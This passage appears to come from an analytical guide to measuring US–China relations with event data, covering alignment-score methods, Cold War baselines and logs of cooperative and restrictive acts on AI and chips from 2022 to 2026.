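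In the first year of a series, the alignment score is the annual score, because there is no history. In a year without acts, Fan and colleagues reduce both the score and the discounted total by 30 per cent, assuming that the influence of old dealings fades when nothing new happens. Without this adjustment, the formula would leave the score unchanged.

The seven acts of 2024 have a mean of −2.43, which gives an annual score of −0.243. The table below shows 2024 as the last year in a short series whose first three years are invented.

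| Year | Acts | Annual score | Discounted total | Updating weight | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (invented) | 4 | +0.400 | 4.0 | 1.00 | +0.400 |
| 2 (invented) | 6 | −0.500 | 8.8 | 0.68 | −0.214 |
| 3 (invented) | 0 | None | 6.2 | None | −0.150 |
| 4 (the 2024 acts) | 7 | −0.243 | 11.3 | 0.62 | −0.207 |

In year 2, the discounted total is 0.7 × 4 + 6 = 8.8, and the six new acts make up 68 per cent of it. The alignment score is therefore 0.32 × 0.400 + 0.68 × (−0.500), or about −0.214. The score moves toward zero in year 3 only because no new acts occurred. It falls again in year 4, although that year's acts are much less hostile on average than those of year 2.

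The updating weights in this example are high because the series is short. If two countries had seven acts every year, the discounted total would settle at about 23.3 and the updating weight at 0.30. A year's weight also rises with the number of acts recorded for it. If the count then doubled to 14 in one year, that year's weight would rise to 0.46, even if the only change was more thorough documentation.

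The choice of code for a single act matters much more in a narrow series than in one that covers the whole relationship. In a settled series with seven acts a year, coding a chip control as an embargo (−8.0) instead of an administrative sanction (−5.0) lowers that year's alignment score by about 0.013. Even replacing an act scored −7 with one scored +3 raises it by only 0.043. Fan and colleagues count a relationship as improving or deteriorating in a given year only if its score changes by more than 0.05, so neither change would be enough. In a series limited to AI, with perhaps two acts a year, the choice between an embargo and an administrative sanction would move the score by 0.045.

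If every year looked like 2024, the US–China alignment score would eventually settle at −0.243. That would be about 2.2 standard deviations below the 2010–2024 average for pairs of countries among the 32 major economies, which was +0.321 with a standard deviation of 0.257.

The rule for empty years is also a bigger problem in a series limited to AI. Suppose such a series begins with one sweeping chip control, scored −7.0, and neither government takes any further action on AI for two years. The alignment score rises from −0.70 to −0.49 and then to −0.34, as though relations were recovering, while the control remains in force. Fan points out that his scores record when governments announce or lift sanctions, whereas the Global Sanctions Database records which sanctions are active. An analyst could keep a separate count of the AI restrictions in force and plot it beside the alignment score.

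The alignment score doesn't separate American acts toward China from Chinese acts toward the United States, so an analyst studying reciprocity would have to split the acts by actor and calculate a score for each. If each meeting in the 2024 list counts once in each direction, the mean is −1.5 for American acts and about +0.9 for Chinese acts. The Chinese mean is based on only three meetings and one military exercise, so adding a single Chinese countermeasure scored at −7.0 would lower it to −0.7.

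## Building a baseline from the Cold War

An analyst can compare the mean of −2.43 for US–China acts in 2024 with scores for US–Soviet relations. Researchers scored those relations for decades, and historians know the worst moments well.

One of the longest series comes from Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff (1993), in *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*. COPDAB stops in 1978, so they coded the next eleven years themselves. For each month from January 1948 to December 1989, they added up the weighted friendly acts and subtracted the weighted hostile ones, separately for each direction. They call the result net cooperation. Because it is a monthly sum using COPDAB's weights, it can fall hundreds of points below zero and is not comparable to an event score between −10 and +10.

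Soviet conduct toward the United States was most hostile in June 1948, when Moscow blockaded West Berlin. Only the Cuban missile crisis of autumn 1962 comes close. The year 1983 is much milder in this series, although Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that September and Soviet negotiators walked out of missile talks at the end of the year. Soviet net cooperation peaked in November 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva.

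Part of the gap between 1962 and 1983 may come from the sources. The original COPDAB coders drew on more than 70, while Schneider and colleagues used two, the *New York Times Index* and *Keesing's Contemporary Archives*. Fewer sources probably yield fewer recorded acts, which would shrink every monthly sum toward zero.

The series is more reliable for changes within a few years, where it corrects some familiar accounts. American conduct toward Moscow turned hostile in the second half of Jimmy Carter's term, and Schneider and colleagues found no significant further drop when Reagan took office. Gorbachev's rise made a difference of about 35 points a month in Soviet net cooperation, but a model that starts the change in December 1984, three months before he took power, fits almost as well.

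### Whether the superpowers answered in kind

*Three-Way Street* (Goldstein and Freeman 1990) is the best-known study of reciprocity in the Cold War. It covers the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989, using data from COPDAB and WEIS. Goldstein and Freeman extended WEIS to June 1989 for the study. The three countries form six directed dyads, each with its own series of net cooperation.

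Their method, vector autoregression, predicts each series from the recent past of all of them. If American conduct toward Moscow depends mainly on earlier American conduct, policy shows inertia. If it also depends on Moscow's earlier conduct, it shows reciprocity. Once the equations are fitted, the researcher can simulate a friendly gesture by one side and calculate its predicted effects on later conduct.

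An invented example shows how this works. Suppose each government's monthly score is half its own score from the month before plus a fifth of the other's. If Moscow makes a single gesture worth +10, Washington's score rises to +2 the next month, stays there for another month, and falls to about +0.6 by the sixth month after the gesture. If Moscow instead adds +10 every month, Washington's score rises until it levels off at about +9.5.

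Goldstein and Freeman's simulations produced a similar result on how long effects last. According to Schneider and colleagues, sustained concessions produced a trend toward cooperation that lasted as long as the concessions continued, and steadily growing concessions worked best.

*Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010) summarises the other findings. All three countries showed both inertia and reciprocity, and none became friendlier after hostile treatment. The United States reciprocated more strongly than the Soviet Union, but over the forty years its reciprocity became less consistent while the Soviet Union's became more consistent. China mattered mostly through its quarrel with the Soviet Union. When both communist powers got on better with the United States, they became more hostile to each other.

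Goldstein and Freeman concluded that relations among the three had improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back", and predicted that major hostility would not return. That prediction has failed. In Fan's series for the United States and Russia, which starts in 1960, the lowest values fall between 2014 and 2024.

Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward also disputed the findings on reciprocity, reporting in 1990 that they found no short-term reciprocity among the three powers. Each government mostly repeated its own past behavior, and the rivals' conduct drifted together around a long-run level, returning to it after a crisis. In *Reciprocity and Norms in U.S.-Soviet Foreign Policy* (1992), Ward and Rajmaira let the strength of memory and reaction vary over time, and found more cooperation and a levelling off of hostility after 1985.

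The answer also depends on how a researcher defines reciprocity. Patchen and Bogumil (1995), in *Testing Alternative Models of Reciprocity Against Interaction During the Cold War*, tested three definitions on US–Soviet events and got results that agreed very little. The best of the three, in which each side adjusts to the earlier gap between its own conduct and its rival's, had only limited support.

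Schneider and colleagues found that the link between American and Soviet cooperation varied widely by presidency. Each point of American net cooperation went with 0.56 points of Soviet net cooperation in the same month under Harry Truman, 0.03 under Lyndon Johnson and 0.46 under Reagan. A same-month link cannot show which side moved first. Under Reagan alone, the previous month's American conduct also predicted Soviet conduct, which is better evidence that Moscow was responding.

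Schneider and colleagues were also unconvinced by Goldstein and Freeman's account of how the Cold War ended, which credited a series of Soviet concessions made without waiting for an American response. They listed 21 such proposals, including the moratorium on nuclear tests, and found that they had no significant effect on Soviet net cooperation beyond the effect of Gorbachev's takeover. They conceded that COPDAB gives little weight to tacit bargaining. Restraint is hard to record in any event data because a government that decides against a new chip control usually leaves nothing to code.

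*The Limits of Reciprocity* (2003), by James Lebovic, covers 1948 to 1991 and finds that both superpowers often did not retaliate against hostile acts. The United States held back more often than the Soviet Union, and both did so more readily after earlier cooperation.

William Dixon's 1986 result may be the most useful one for technology. He used COPDAB to examine whether a state replies in the field where the other acted or in a different one. Crescenzi and colleagues report that both superpowers tended to answer political acts with political acts, but that American military and cultural replies often followed Soviet acts in other fields. If Beijing answered an American chip control by limiting mineral exports, a series confined to AI would show the American act but no reply.

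On balance, the studies support strong inertia and weak reciprocity. In *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity* (1995), Goldstein built a formal model on that basis, using the United States and China as his case. He found that two governments can sustain cooperation nearly as well by returning only part of a favour or an injury as by returning all of it, provided both care enough about the future.

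However, reciprocity does not guarantee that relations will improve. Goldstein and Jon Pevehouse found in 1997 that Serb forces in Bosnia responded in kind to the international community. In *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* (2001), Goldstein, Pevehouse and two co-authors studied twelve directed and mutual relationships in that region. Nearly all the pairs in sustained conflict reciprocated, but reciprocity did not predict whether they would cooperate more in the long run.

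### An index built on military force

The Militarized Interstate Disputes (MID) data, from the Correlates of War project, provide a different kind of hostility index. They include a dispute only if at least one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. Each state gets a hostility level for its most serious action in the dispute: 1 for no military action, 2 for a threat of force, 3 for a display of force, 4 for use of force and 5 for war.

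The index does not measure cooperation, so a year with a treaty and a year with no contact look the same. It also omits economic pressure. A government could cut its rival off from every advanced chip without creating an entry, unless one side also moved troops or threatened to. Crescenzi and colleagues add that each dispute combines acts of very different severity, which makes it hard to trace who responded to whom.

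Sanctions count as serious conflict in event scores. Fan compared his yearly scores with events that other researchers had documented since 1950. In a year when one country imposed a new sanction on another, the pair's mean event score was about 2.2 points lower than its usual level would suggest. A dispute in which a state used force short of war lowered the score by 2.0 points, and the outbreak of war lowered it by 5.0. An analyst can use the MID data as a separate warning that a quarrel over chips is turning into a military one, but those data can't supply a baseline for the quarrel itself.

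### A friendly year and a hostile one

Fan prints the full list of US–Soviet acts for 1972, the high point of détente.

| Act | Code | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of Basic Principles | 019 | +5.0 |
| Grain deal | 061 | +6.0 |
| President Nixon's visit to Moscow | 042 | +6.0 |
| Environmental agreement | 057 | +6.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 057 | +7.0 |
| Trade agreement | 057 | +7.0 |
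| Agreement on the Apollo–Soyuz space mission | 057 | +7.5 |
| Agreement on incidents at sea | 057 | +8.0 |
| SALT I arms control accords | 057 | +9.0 |
| Mean | | +6.89 |

CAMEO classes only the grain deal as a material act and the other eight as verbal, although six of those are signed agreements, which bind governments more than talks do. Context also raised some of the scores. Nixon's visit and Blinken's 2024 visit have the same code and the same standard weight of +1.9, but Nixon's scores +6.0 and Blinken's +3.0.

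It is suspicious that the 1972 list contains no hostile acts. In May 1972, the month of the Moscow summit, the United States was mining the harbours of North Vietnam, which the Soviet Union was arming. Fan's list for 2022 counts American military aid to Ukraine as a hostile act toward Russia, at −8.0. As an illustration, if the same rule added the mining and the Soviet arms supplies to the 1972 list at −8.0 each, the mean would fall from +6.89 to +4.18, which would still indicate friendly relations, but much less so.

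Fan publishes no such list for 1962 or 1983. The nearest hostile year scored by the same procedure is 2022, for the United States and Russia. That list has six acts: military aid (−8.0), sweeping sanctions (−7.5), Russia's suspension from the UN Human Rights Council (−6.5), Biden's "war criminal" remark (−5.5), a condemnation in the UN General Assembly (−4.5) and a prisoner exchange (+7.0). Their mean is −4.17, about 11 points below the mean for 1972. Without the prisoner exchange, it would be −6.4.

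That makes 2022 a usable marker for the hostile end of the scale, although it isn't a Cold War year. Fan's running score puts relations in parts of 2014–2024 below those of 1962, when the two countries came close to nuclear war. Both the yearly mean and the running score smooth out short crises, and neither gives extra weight to crises that came close to war. An analyst should therefore describe a low score as a long run of hostile conduct and use other evidence to assess the risk of war.

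The best general baseline is the full series of yearly US–Soviet alignment scores, which Fan has made public. Fan divides the series into the Cold War of 1960–1968, détente in 1968–1979 and a second Cold War in 1979–1990. Averaging each period separately gives three reference levels, each with its own range. A single average for all thirty years would hide the difference between events such as the missile crisis and the Moscow summit.

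The Cold War record of the United States and China is a helpful second baseline because it involves the same two governments as today, though in the 1960s they had little trade to restrict and no embassies in each other's capitals. In Fan's series, their alignment score rose from near −0.4 in the 1960s to about +0.4 after Nixon's opening to Beijing in 1972.

### Cold War acts that resemble acts on AI

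To judge whether a particular agreement on AI is unusual, an analyst needs to compare it with Cold War acts of the same kind, because a general baseline cannot show this. Four such acts stand out.

The first hotline, agreed in June 1963, was a teleprinter link that let Washington and Moscow exchange messages quickly in a crisis. In September 1971 the two governments signed an agreement on nuclear accidents that required each to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. A third agreement, signed at the Moscow summit in May 1972, set up a joint commission for cooperation in science and technology. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies also restricted exports through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It kept lists of strategic goods, later including computers, that members were not to sell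 freely to the Soviet bloc.

The scores below are illustrative and modelled on Fan's published scores. The hotline and the accidents agreement have the same score as the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, and the science agreement has the same score as the environmental agreement. CoCom's score is the middle of the range for a chip control on all of China.

| Cold War act | Closest act on AI | Code | Illustrative score |
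|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Channel for AI incidents, agreed in 2026 | 057 | +8.0 |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | Channel for AI incidents, agreed in 2026 | 057 | +8.0 |
| Science and technology agreement, 1972 | AI dialogue, agreed in 2026 | 057 | +6.5 |
| CoCom, from 1949 | Chip export controls | 163 | −7.0 |

The three agreements score high because governments signed them. An announcement that two governments will set up a channel would score +4.0, half the hotline's score, even if the channel did the same job. The Declaration of Basic Principles is a closer model than the accidents agreement for the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, because it was also a statement by leaders. Fan gives the declaration a published score of +5.0.

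The hotline came only eight months after the missile crisis, and the thaw that followed was short. Schneider and colleagues describe relations as worsening again with the Vietnam war. A crisis channel can therefore receive a high cooperation score even when relations are deeply hostile before and after it, and that hostility may even contribute to the score.

The science agreement is missing from Fan's nine acts for 1972. Adding it at +6.5 would lower the mean only from +6.89 to +6.85. But an analyst searching the list for cooperation on technology would find only the space mission and miss the broadest agreement of the year.

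CoCom is the hardest to handle because it was a standing arrangement, and event data record changes. If a coder enters it once, when it was founded, the 30 per cent yearly discount leaves 17 per cent of its weight after five years and under 3 per cent after ten, though the controls stayed in force for more than forty years. CoCom was also an informal body that worked largely in private, so its revisions of the lists were less likely to be reported in newspapers than a new American chip rule is today. The Cold War baseline therefore understates how restrictive the period was on technology and makes present conduct look worse than it should.

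An analyst can partly correct for this in two ways. The first is to look for public, dated decisions, such as Carter's curbs on high-technology exports in January 1980 after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Those curbs are the fairest match for a single chip control, and their illustrative score would also be about −7.0. The second is to count the restrictions in force each year for both rivalries, so that CoCom appears in every year from 1949 to 1994.

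### One method for both rivalries

World averages are of no use as a Cold War baseline for great-power relations because most of the acts they include come from pairs of countries that are not rivals. According to Fan and colleagues, the mean event score over all pairs of countries improved from 2.33 for 1950–1990 to 3.70 for 2010–2024, yet US–Russian relations reached their lowest point in Fan's series during the later period.

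The original COPDAB and the archived WEIS, both coded by hand, end in 1978, and GDELT begins in 1979, so there is no overlap for joining the old series to the modern one. To get an overlap, an analyst has to rely on updates like the one by Schneider and colleagues, which changed the sources.

Even where two series overlap, they agree only moderately. Schneider and colleagues compared their monthly figures with WEIS and found correlations of 0.45 for Soviet conduct and 0.48 for American conduct over 1966–1989, and of 0.52 and 0.61 from 1979 on. If an analyst rescales two such series to the same average and spread, the typical monthly gap between them is still about 1.05 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.45, and about 0.9 at 0.61. Switching series therefore introduces an error about as large as the ordinary variation the analyst wants to study.

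The other common technique, which predicts one series from the other, understates extreme months. With a correlation of 0.45, a month two standard deviations below average in COPDAB would be only 0.9 below in the converted series. The missile crisis would look like a moderately bad month, and today's conflicts, which need no conversion, would look worse by comparison.

Using Fan's procedure for both rivalries avoids these joins, because the language model, the prompt and the reference cases for scoring are the same for every pair of countries. If the model scores sanctions as too hostile in general, it probably does so for both Moscow and Beijing, and much of the error cancels out when the two rivalries are compared.

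Errors that change over time do not cancel out. In Fan's check against documented events, a new sanction was associated with a yearly mean 2.5 points lower before 1990 but only 1.8 points lower afterward. For a dispute involving force short of war, the difference shrank from 2.2 points to 0.9. Later years contain more recorded acts, so each one may affect the mean less. A one-point fall in the 2020s may therefore reflect a graver event than a one-point fall in the 1960s.

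Fan's database is particularly weak on sanctions relief. It misses such relief more often in earlier decades, and before 1990 relief added almost nothing to the yearly score (+0.01, compared with +0.66 later). So if Washington eases a chip control and the score improves, that is not evidence that the move did more for relations than a similar concession to Moscow would have.

The effect of hindsight is harder to measure. The model works from present-day histories, in which 1972 is the year of détente, and this may be why the Vietnam war is absent from that year's list. Histories of US–China relations in the 2020s have not yet settled on an account. COPDAB and WEIS are valuable here because their sources reported events as they happened. Without joining the old series to Fan's, an analyst can rank the years by hostility in each and treat any year whose rank differs sharply between them as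 doubtful.

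## Recording cooperative acts on AI, 2023 to 2026

Between November 2023 and November 2026, the American and Chinese governments promised talks on AI four times and held them twice. They also announced a shared view on human control of nuclear weapons, and American officials say the two presidents reached another on military AI.

Each act in the list needs a date, an actor, a code, and a note of what was promised and whether it happened. Most of this information comes from readouts, the summaries that governments publish after a meeting. Each government writes its own, so two readouts of the same meeting can differ a lot.

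The list should cover only what the two governments did toward each other. It therefore leaves out Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which both attended along with many other governments. It also leaves out ordinary summits unless they produced something specific on AI.

### The first promise and the Geneva talks

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California on 15 November 2023, and their governments announced a new channel for consultation on AI. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that without common objectives the channel could become a forum for "ritual airing of grievances". The announcement is coded as an intention to meet (036). Fan's published lists contain no act with this code, so this illustration uses the standard weight of +4.0.

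US and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included Seth Center, the acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the technology and industry ministries, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, infers from the makeup of the delegations that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to manage relations with Washington, while Washington wanted a specialist discussion of AI risks.

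The two readouts were similar in tone but listed different complaints. SecurityWeek reported that the American one called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese one said that the two sides exchanged views "in-depth, professionally, and constructively". The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions such as the chip controls. Beijing also wanted the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI, according to Geopolitechs' translation of the Chinese readout, but Washington did not endorse this.

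China-US Focus (2024) notes that the meeting produced no decisions and no joint statement. The meeting therefore gets one row, coded as a meeting at a third location (044), with an illustrative score of +4.5 modelled on the defence chiefs' meeting in Singapore. Coding it as negotiation (046) would overstate the cooperation because the two sides were not bargaining over terms. The complaints go in a note because Austin's complaints in Singapore got no separate row.

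CAMEO treats a promise to hold talks and the talks themselves as two events, which can distort an average. Suppose a year contains one chip control, scored −7.0, and one round of talks, scored +4.0. The mean is −1.5. If the analyst also enters the promise to hold those talks, at +4.0, the mean rises to +0.3, which changes the year's score from hostile to mildly friendly.

A workable rule is to record a promise of talks on the day the governments make it, then replace it with the talks if they follow in the same calendar year. If the talks come in a later year, both entries stay because they belong to different annual averages, as with the 2023 promise and the 2024 talks. The cut-off is arbitrary, since a promise made in December and kept in January counts twice, but it is simple and fits the earlier advice to record an eased sanction only once. The same rule should apply to a threatened restriction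 and the restriction that follows.

In August 2024, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and Chinese officials agreed to hold a second round of intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. That round never took place under Biden. The pledge belongs in the log but should not get a score, because it only extended a process the two presidents had already started. A repeated pledge should count again only if it adds something an outsider can check, such as a new channel, a new subject or a fixed date.

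### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time during Biden's presidency in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House announced that the two sides had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs calls this the first time the two countries' leaders formally confirmed that AI should not make such decisions on its own.

The sentence as reported does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Software that codes one sentence at a time would file it under nuclear weapons, so a person has to add it to an AI list.

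Before recording the statement as a joint act, an analyst should compare the verbs and the scope in the official American and Chinese texts. "The two leaders affirmed" describes an agreement, while "President Xi stressed" describes only Xi's view. Scope matters because control over the decision to use nuclear weapons is narrower than control over nuclear weapons, which could also cover early-warning systems and the choice of targets.

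The statement counts as an expression of accord (019) because it did not require either government to do anything new. A signed agreement usually contains duties, such as the notifications in the 1971 accidents agreement, and outsiders can often see whether a government performs them. Nobody outside the two governments can check how they would decide to launch.

A signature alone doesn't determine the code. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Declaration of Basic Principles, and Fan still codes it 019. Its score of +5.0 illustrates how Lima might be scored, though it may be a little high for Lima because the declaration was a much fuller text.

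### An empty year and a one-sided announcement

The AI talks lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Geopolitechs describes his administration as lukewarm about resuming them and more concerned with chip controls and access to computing power. Trump and Xi reached a trade deal in South Korea that autumn. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) leads with Chinese commitments on fentanyl, critical minerals and an end to retaliation against American chipmakers. Ending the retaliation eases a restriction, so it belongs with the chip measures.

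There is better evidence that no official AI talks took place in 2025. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported in July 2026 on plans for what would be the first official US–China dialogue on AI under the current administration. The list therefore has no AI talks or joint statements for 2025.

Trump and Xi held their first summit of 2026 in Beijing on 14 and 15 May (Heritage Foundation, *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published on 17 May, opens with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and plans for Xi to visit Washington. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had also agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI.

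Geopolitechs noted at the time that Washington had not formally announced any such dialogue. When Fox News asked Trump about guardrails, he said he and Xi had discussed them but that it was hard to agree on any while the two countries were competing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors.

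When two governments' accounts differ, it is safest to code the weaker act that both accounts support and put the stronger claim in a note. In May, both accounts supported only a discussion of AI at a summit that covered many other topics, so the log records the promise of a dialogue without a score. The promise would have dropped out of the scored list anyway once talks took place in September.

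### New York and Washington, September 2026

Those talks came on 20 September, during trade negotiations in New York. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team and Bessent the American one. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions the AI discussion in a single sentence at the end. Officials who handled tariffs had taken over the subject from the diplomats and security officials in charge in Geneva, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls were not on the agenda.

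China's commerce ministry called the New York talks the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held their first AI talks in Geneva, so software that detects only the word "first" might score the New York talks too highly for being new.

The New York talks are coded as a consultation (040), with an illustrative score of +4.0. This coding is modeled on the 2024 resumption of talks on military incidents at sea, which also followed a gap of about two years. At the meeting, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Beijing had not replied by the next day. The proposal shows which country moved first, so a directed record could give it its own row, from the United States to China. A record that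 treats the pair as one unit merges it into the agreement that followed five days later.

That agreement resulted from Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments published separate lists of outcomes. The White House list appears in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese list appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

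| Point | White House | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreed to establish a channel for SI incidents | Agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents |

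"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but Beijing's own list uses "AI" throughout. The difference does not affect the event code, but anyone searching for American acts by keyword now needs both terms.

The dates could matter more, because a meeting in October would have satisfied the American text but not the Chinese one. Using the later of two deadlines is fairer, so the governments had until 30 November. Both texts also refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests that the governments counted New York as an earlier one. Yet on 8 October, when a Bloomberg reporter asked when the new mechanism would hold its first meeting, the Chinese foreign ministry gave no date and referred the question to the department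 in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

The dialogue and the incident channel get one row, coded 036 with an illustrative score of +4.0, because each text puts them in the same item. Beijing had already announced a dialogue in May, but the row still counts because the channel and the November date were new and Washington had now formally agreed. Fan gives the 1972 summit agreements separate rows, but the two governments signed those as separate documents.

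The September agreement does not count as a formal agreement (057), which would score nearer to +8.0, because the list released by the White House announced a plan and left the details open. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), published shortly before the list, also described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the list does not define "incident". If the governments later sign rules for the channel, that will be a new act with its own row.

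Three days after the visit, Guo repeated that China was willing to keep communicating with the United States through the AI dialogue, as Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reported. The remark gets no score because it adds nothing to the agreement, and counting such remarks would let a government improve its record by holding more press conferences.

American officials also set limits on the dialogue. Stan reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". His statement concerns the scope of the talks and does not accuse or threaten China, so it does not need to be recorded as a hostile event.

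### Shenzhen, November 2026

Expectations rose again before the presidents' third meeting of the year. On 10 November, Bessent said the meeting would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later the November talks were still due, and officials had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

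Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Three accounts later described what they had agreed on AI.

According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance is an aggregator, so an analyst should check its report against the interview.

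Bessent went further the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would be much broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

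The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. Xi had urged the same at the White House in September. The account also reports that Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". It mentions neither guardrails nor an agreement on military decisions.

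In May, Beijing had announced an agreement that Washington did not confirm, and this time Washington announced one without Beijing's confirmation. Under the same rule, the weakest reading that fits all three accounts is that both presidents favoured cooperation on AI safety. That is an expression of accord (019), with an illustrative score of +3.4, the standard weight. If Beijing confirmed Bessent's version, the score should rise to at least the +5.0 given to Lima.

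EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that, on the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Trump's remark was about international regulation in general, so it isn't a hostile act toward China. But it makes a binding agreement on guardrails less likely, which is another reason to keep the Shenzhen score low.

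### Promises that governments do not keep

A limited search found no report that the dialogue held its promised exchange by the end of November. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but none of the three accounts calls this a session of the dialogue. The search also found no sign that the incident channel was operating. Either may have happened in private, so the log should list both as "not confirmed" for now.

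Coders don't record a missed deadline as an event, because neither government has taken an action they could code. The September agreement therefore keeps its score, with a note about the missed deadline. If one government publicly called off the talks, that would be a separate hostile act, scored −6.5 under "halt negotiations" in Schrodt's table. The next chance for an update is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

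The full log has nine entries, six of them scored. All the scores are illustrations.

| Date | Act | Who announced it | Carried out? | Code | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023 | Agreement to hold talks on AI | Both | Yes, in May 2024 | 036 | +4.0 |
| 14 May 2024 | Geneva talks | Both | Complete in itself | 044 | +4.5 |
| August 2024 | Agreement to hold a second round | Reported from the Sullivan talks | No | 036 | None (repeat) |
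| 16 November 2024 | Lima statement on nuclear weapons | White House, as a joint view | Cannot be checked | 019 | +5.0 |
| May 2026 | Agreement to launch a dialogue | Beijing | Yes, in September | 036 | None (replaced by the talks) |
| 20 September 2026 | New York talks on AI | Beijing; the US proposal was also public | Complete in itself | 040 | +4.0 |
| 25 September 2026 | Agreement on a regular dialogue and an incident channel | Both | Not confirmed | 036 | +4.0 |
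| 28 September 2026 | China restates its willingness to talk | Beijing | Not applicable | 036 | None (repeat) |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen: shared support for cooperation on AI | Both; Washington claims more | Cannot be checked | 019 | +3.4 |

Every act on the list is verbal. A stricter analyst could remove the two scored promises, from November 2023 and September 2026, and count only the talks and statements. That would leave four cooperative acts in three years, with none in 2023 or 2025.

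## Recording restrictive acts on AI and chips, 2022 to 2026

Under the counting rules below, the United States took seven restrictive acts against China over AI and chips between October 2022 and early December 2026, and China took two against the United States. All nine were material acts rather than statements. Almost all the cooperative acts on AI were verbal, and the only material ones were the five times the two governments eased restrictions.

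The totals depend heavily on those counting rules, because one American notice blacklisted 140 organisations, several controls named no country, and one regulation never came into use.

### Licences, blacklists and sanctions

Most of the American measures come from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls. Its basic tool is the licence requirement, which makes exporters apply before shipping a listed item. Each rule also sets the standard for reviewing applications. Under a "presumption of denial", officials normally refuse them, while under case-by-case review they weigh each one. A licence requirement can therefore amount to a near-total ban or only a delay, but both get the same CAMEO code.

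The Entity List names organisations that officials have reason to think are acting against American security or foreign policy. Selling to them usually requires a licence, even for ordinary goods. BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) explains that a committee from several departments adds names by majority vote but can remove them only by unanimous vote. Because one department can block a removal, a shortage of removals is weak evidence of hostility.

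Sanctions in the strict sense usually come from the Treasury. They can freeze a target's assets and forbid Americans to deal with it at all. None of the acts in this list is a sanction in that sense, although news reports often call all three instruments sanctions.

American controls also reach goods made abroad. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, a machine that a Dutch or Japanese company makes with American technology may need an American licence before it goes to China. Beijing requires export licences for minerals and other dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with permission.

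### The October 2022 controls and their revisions

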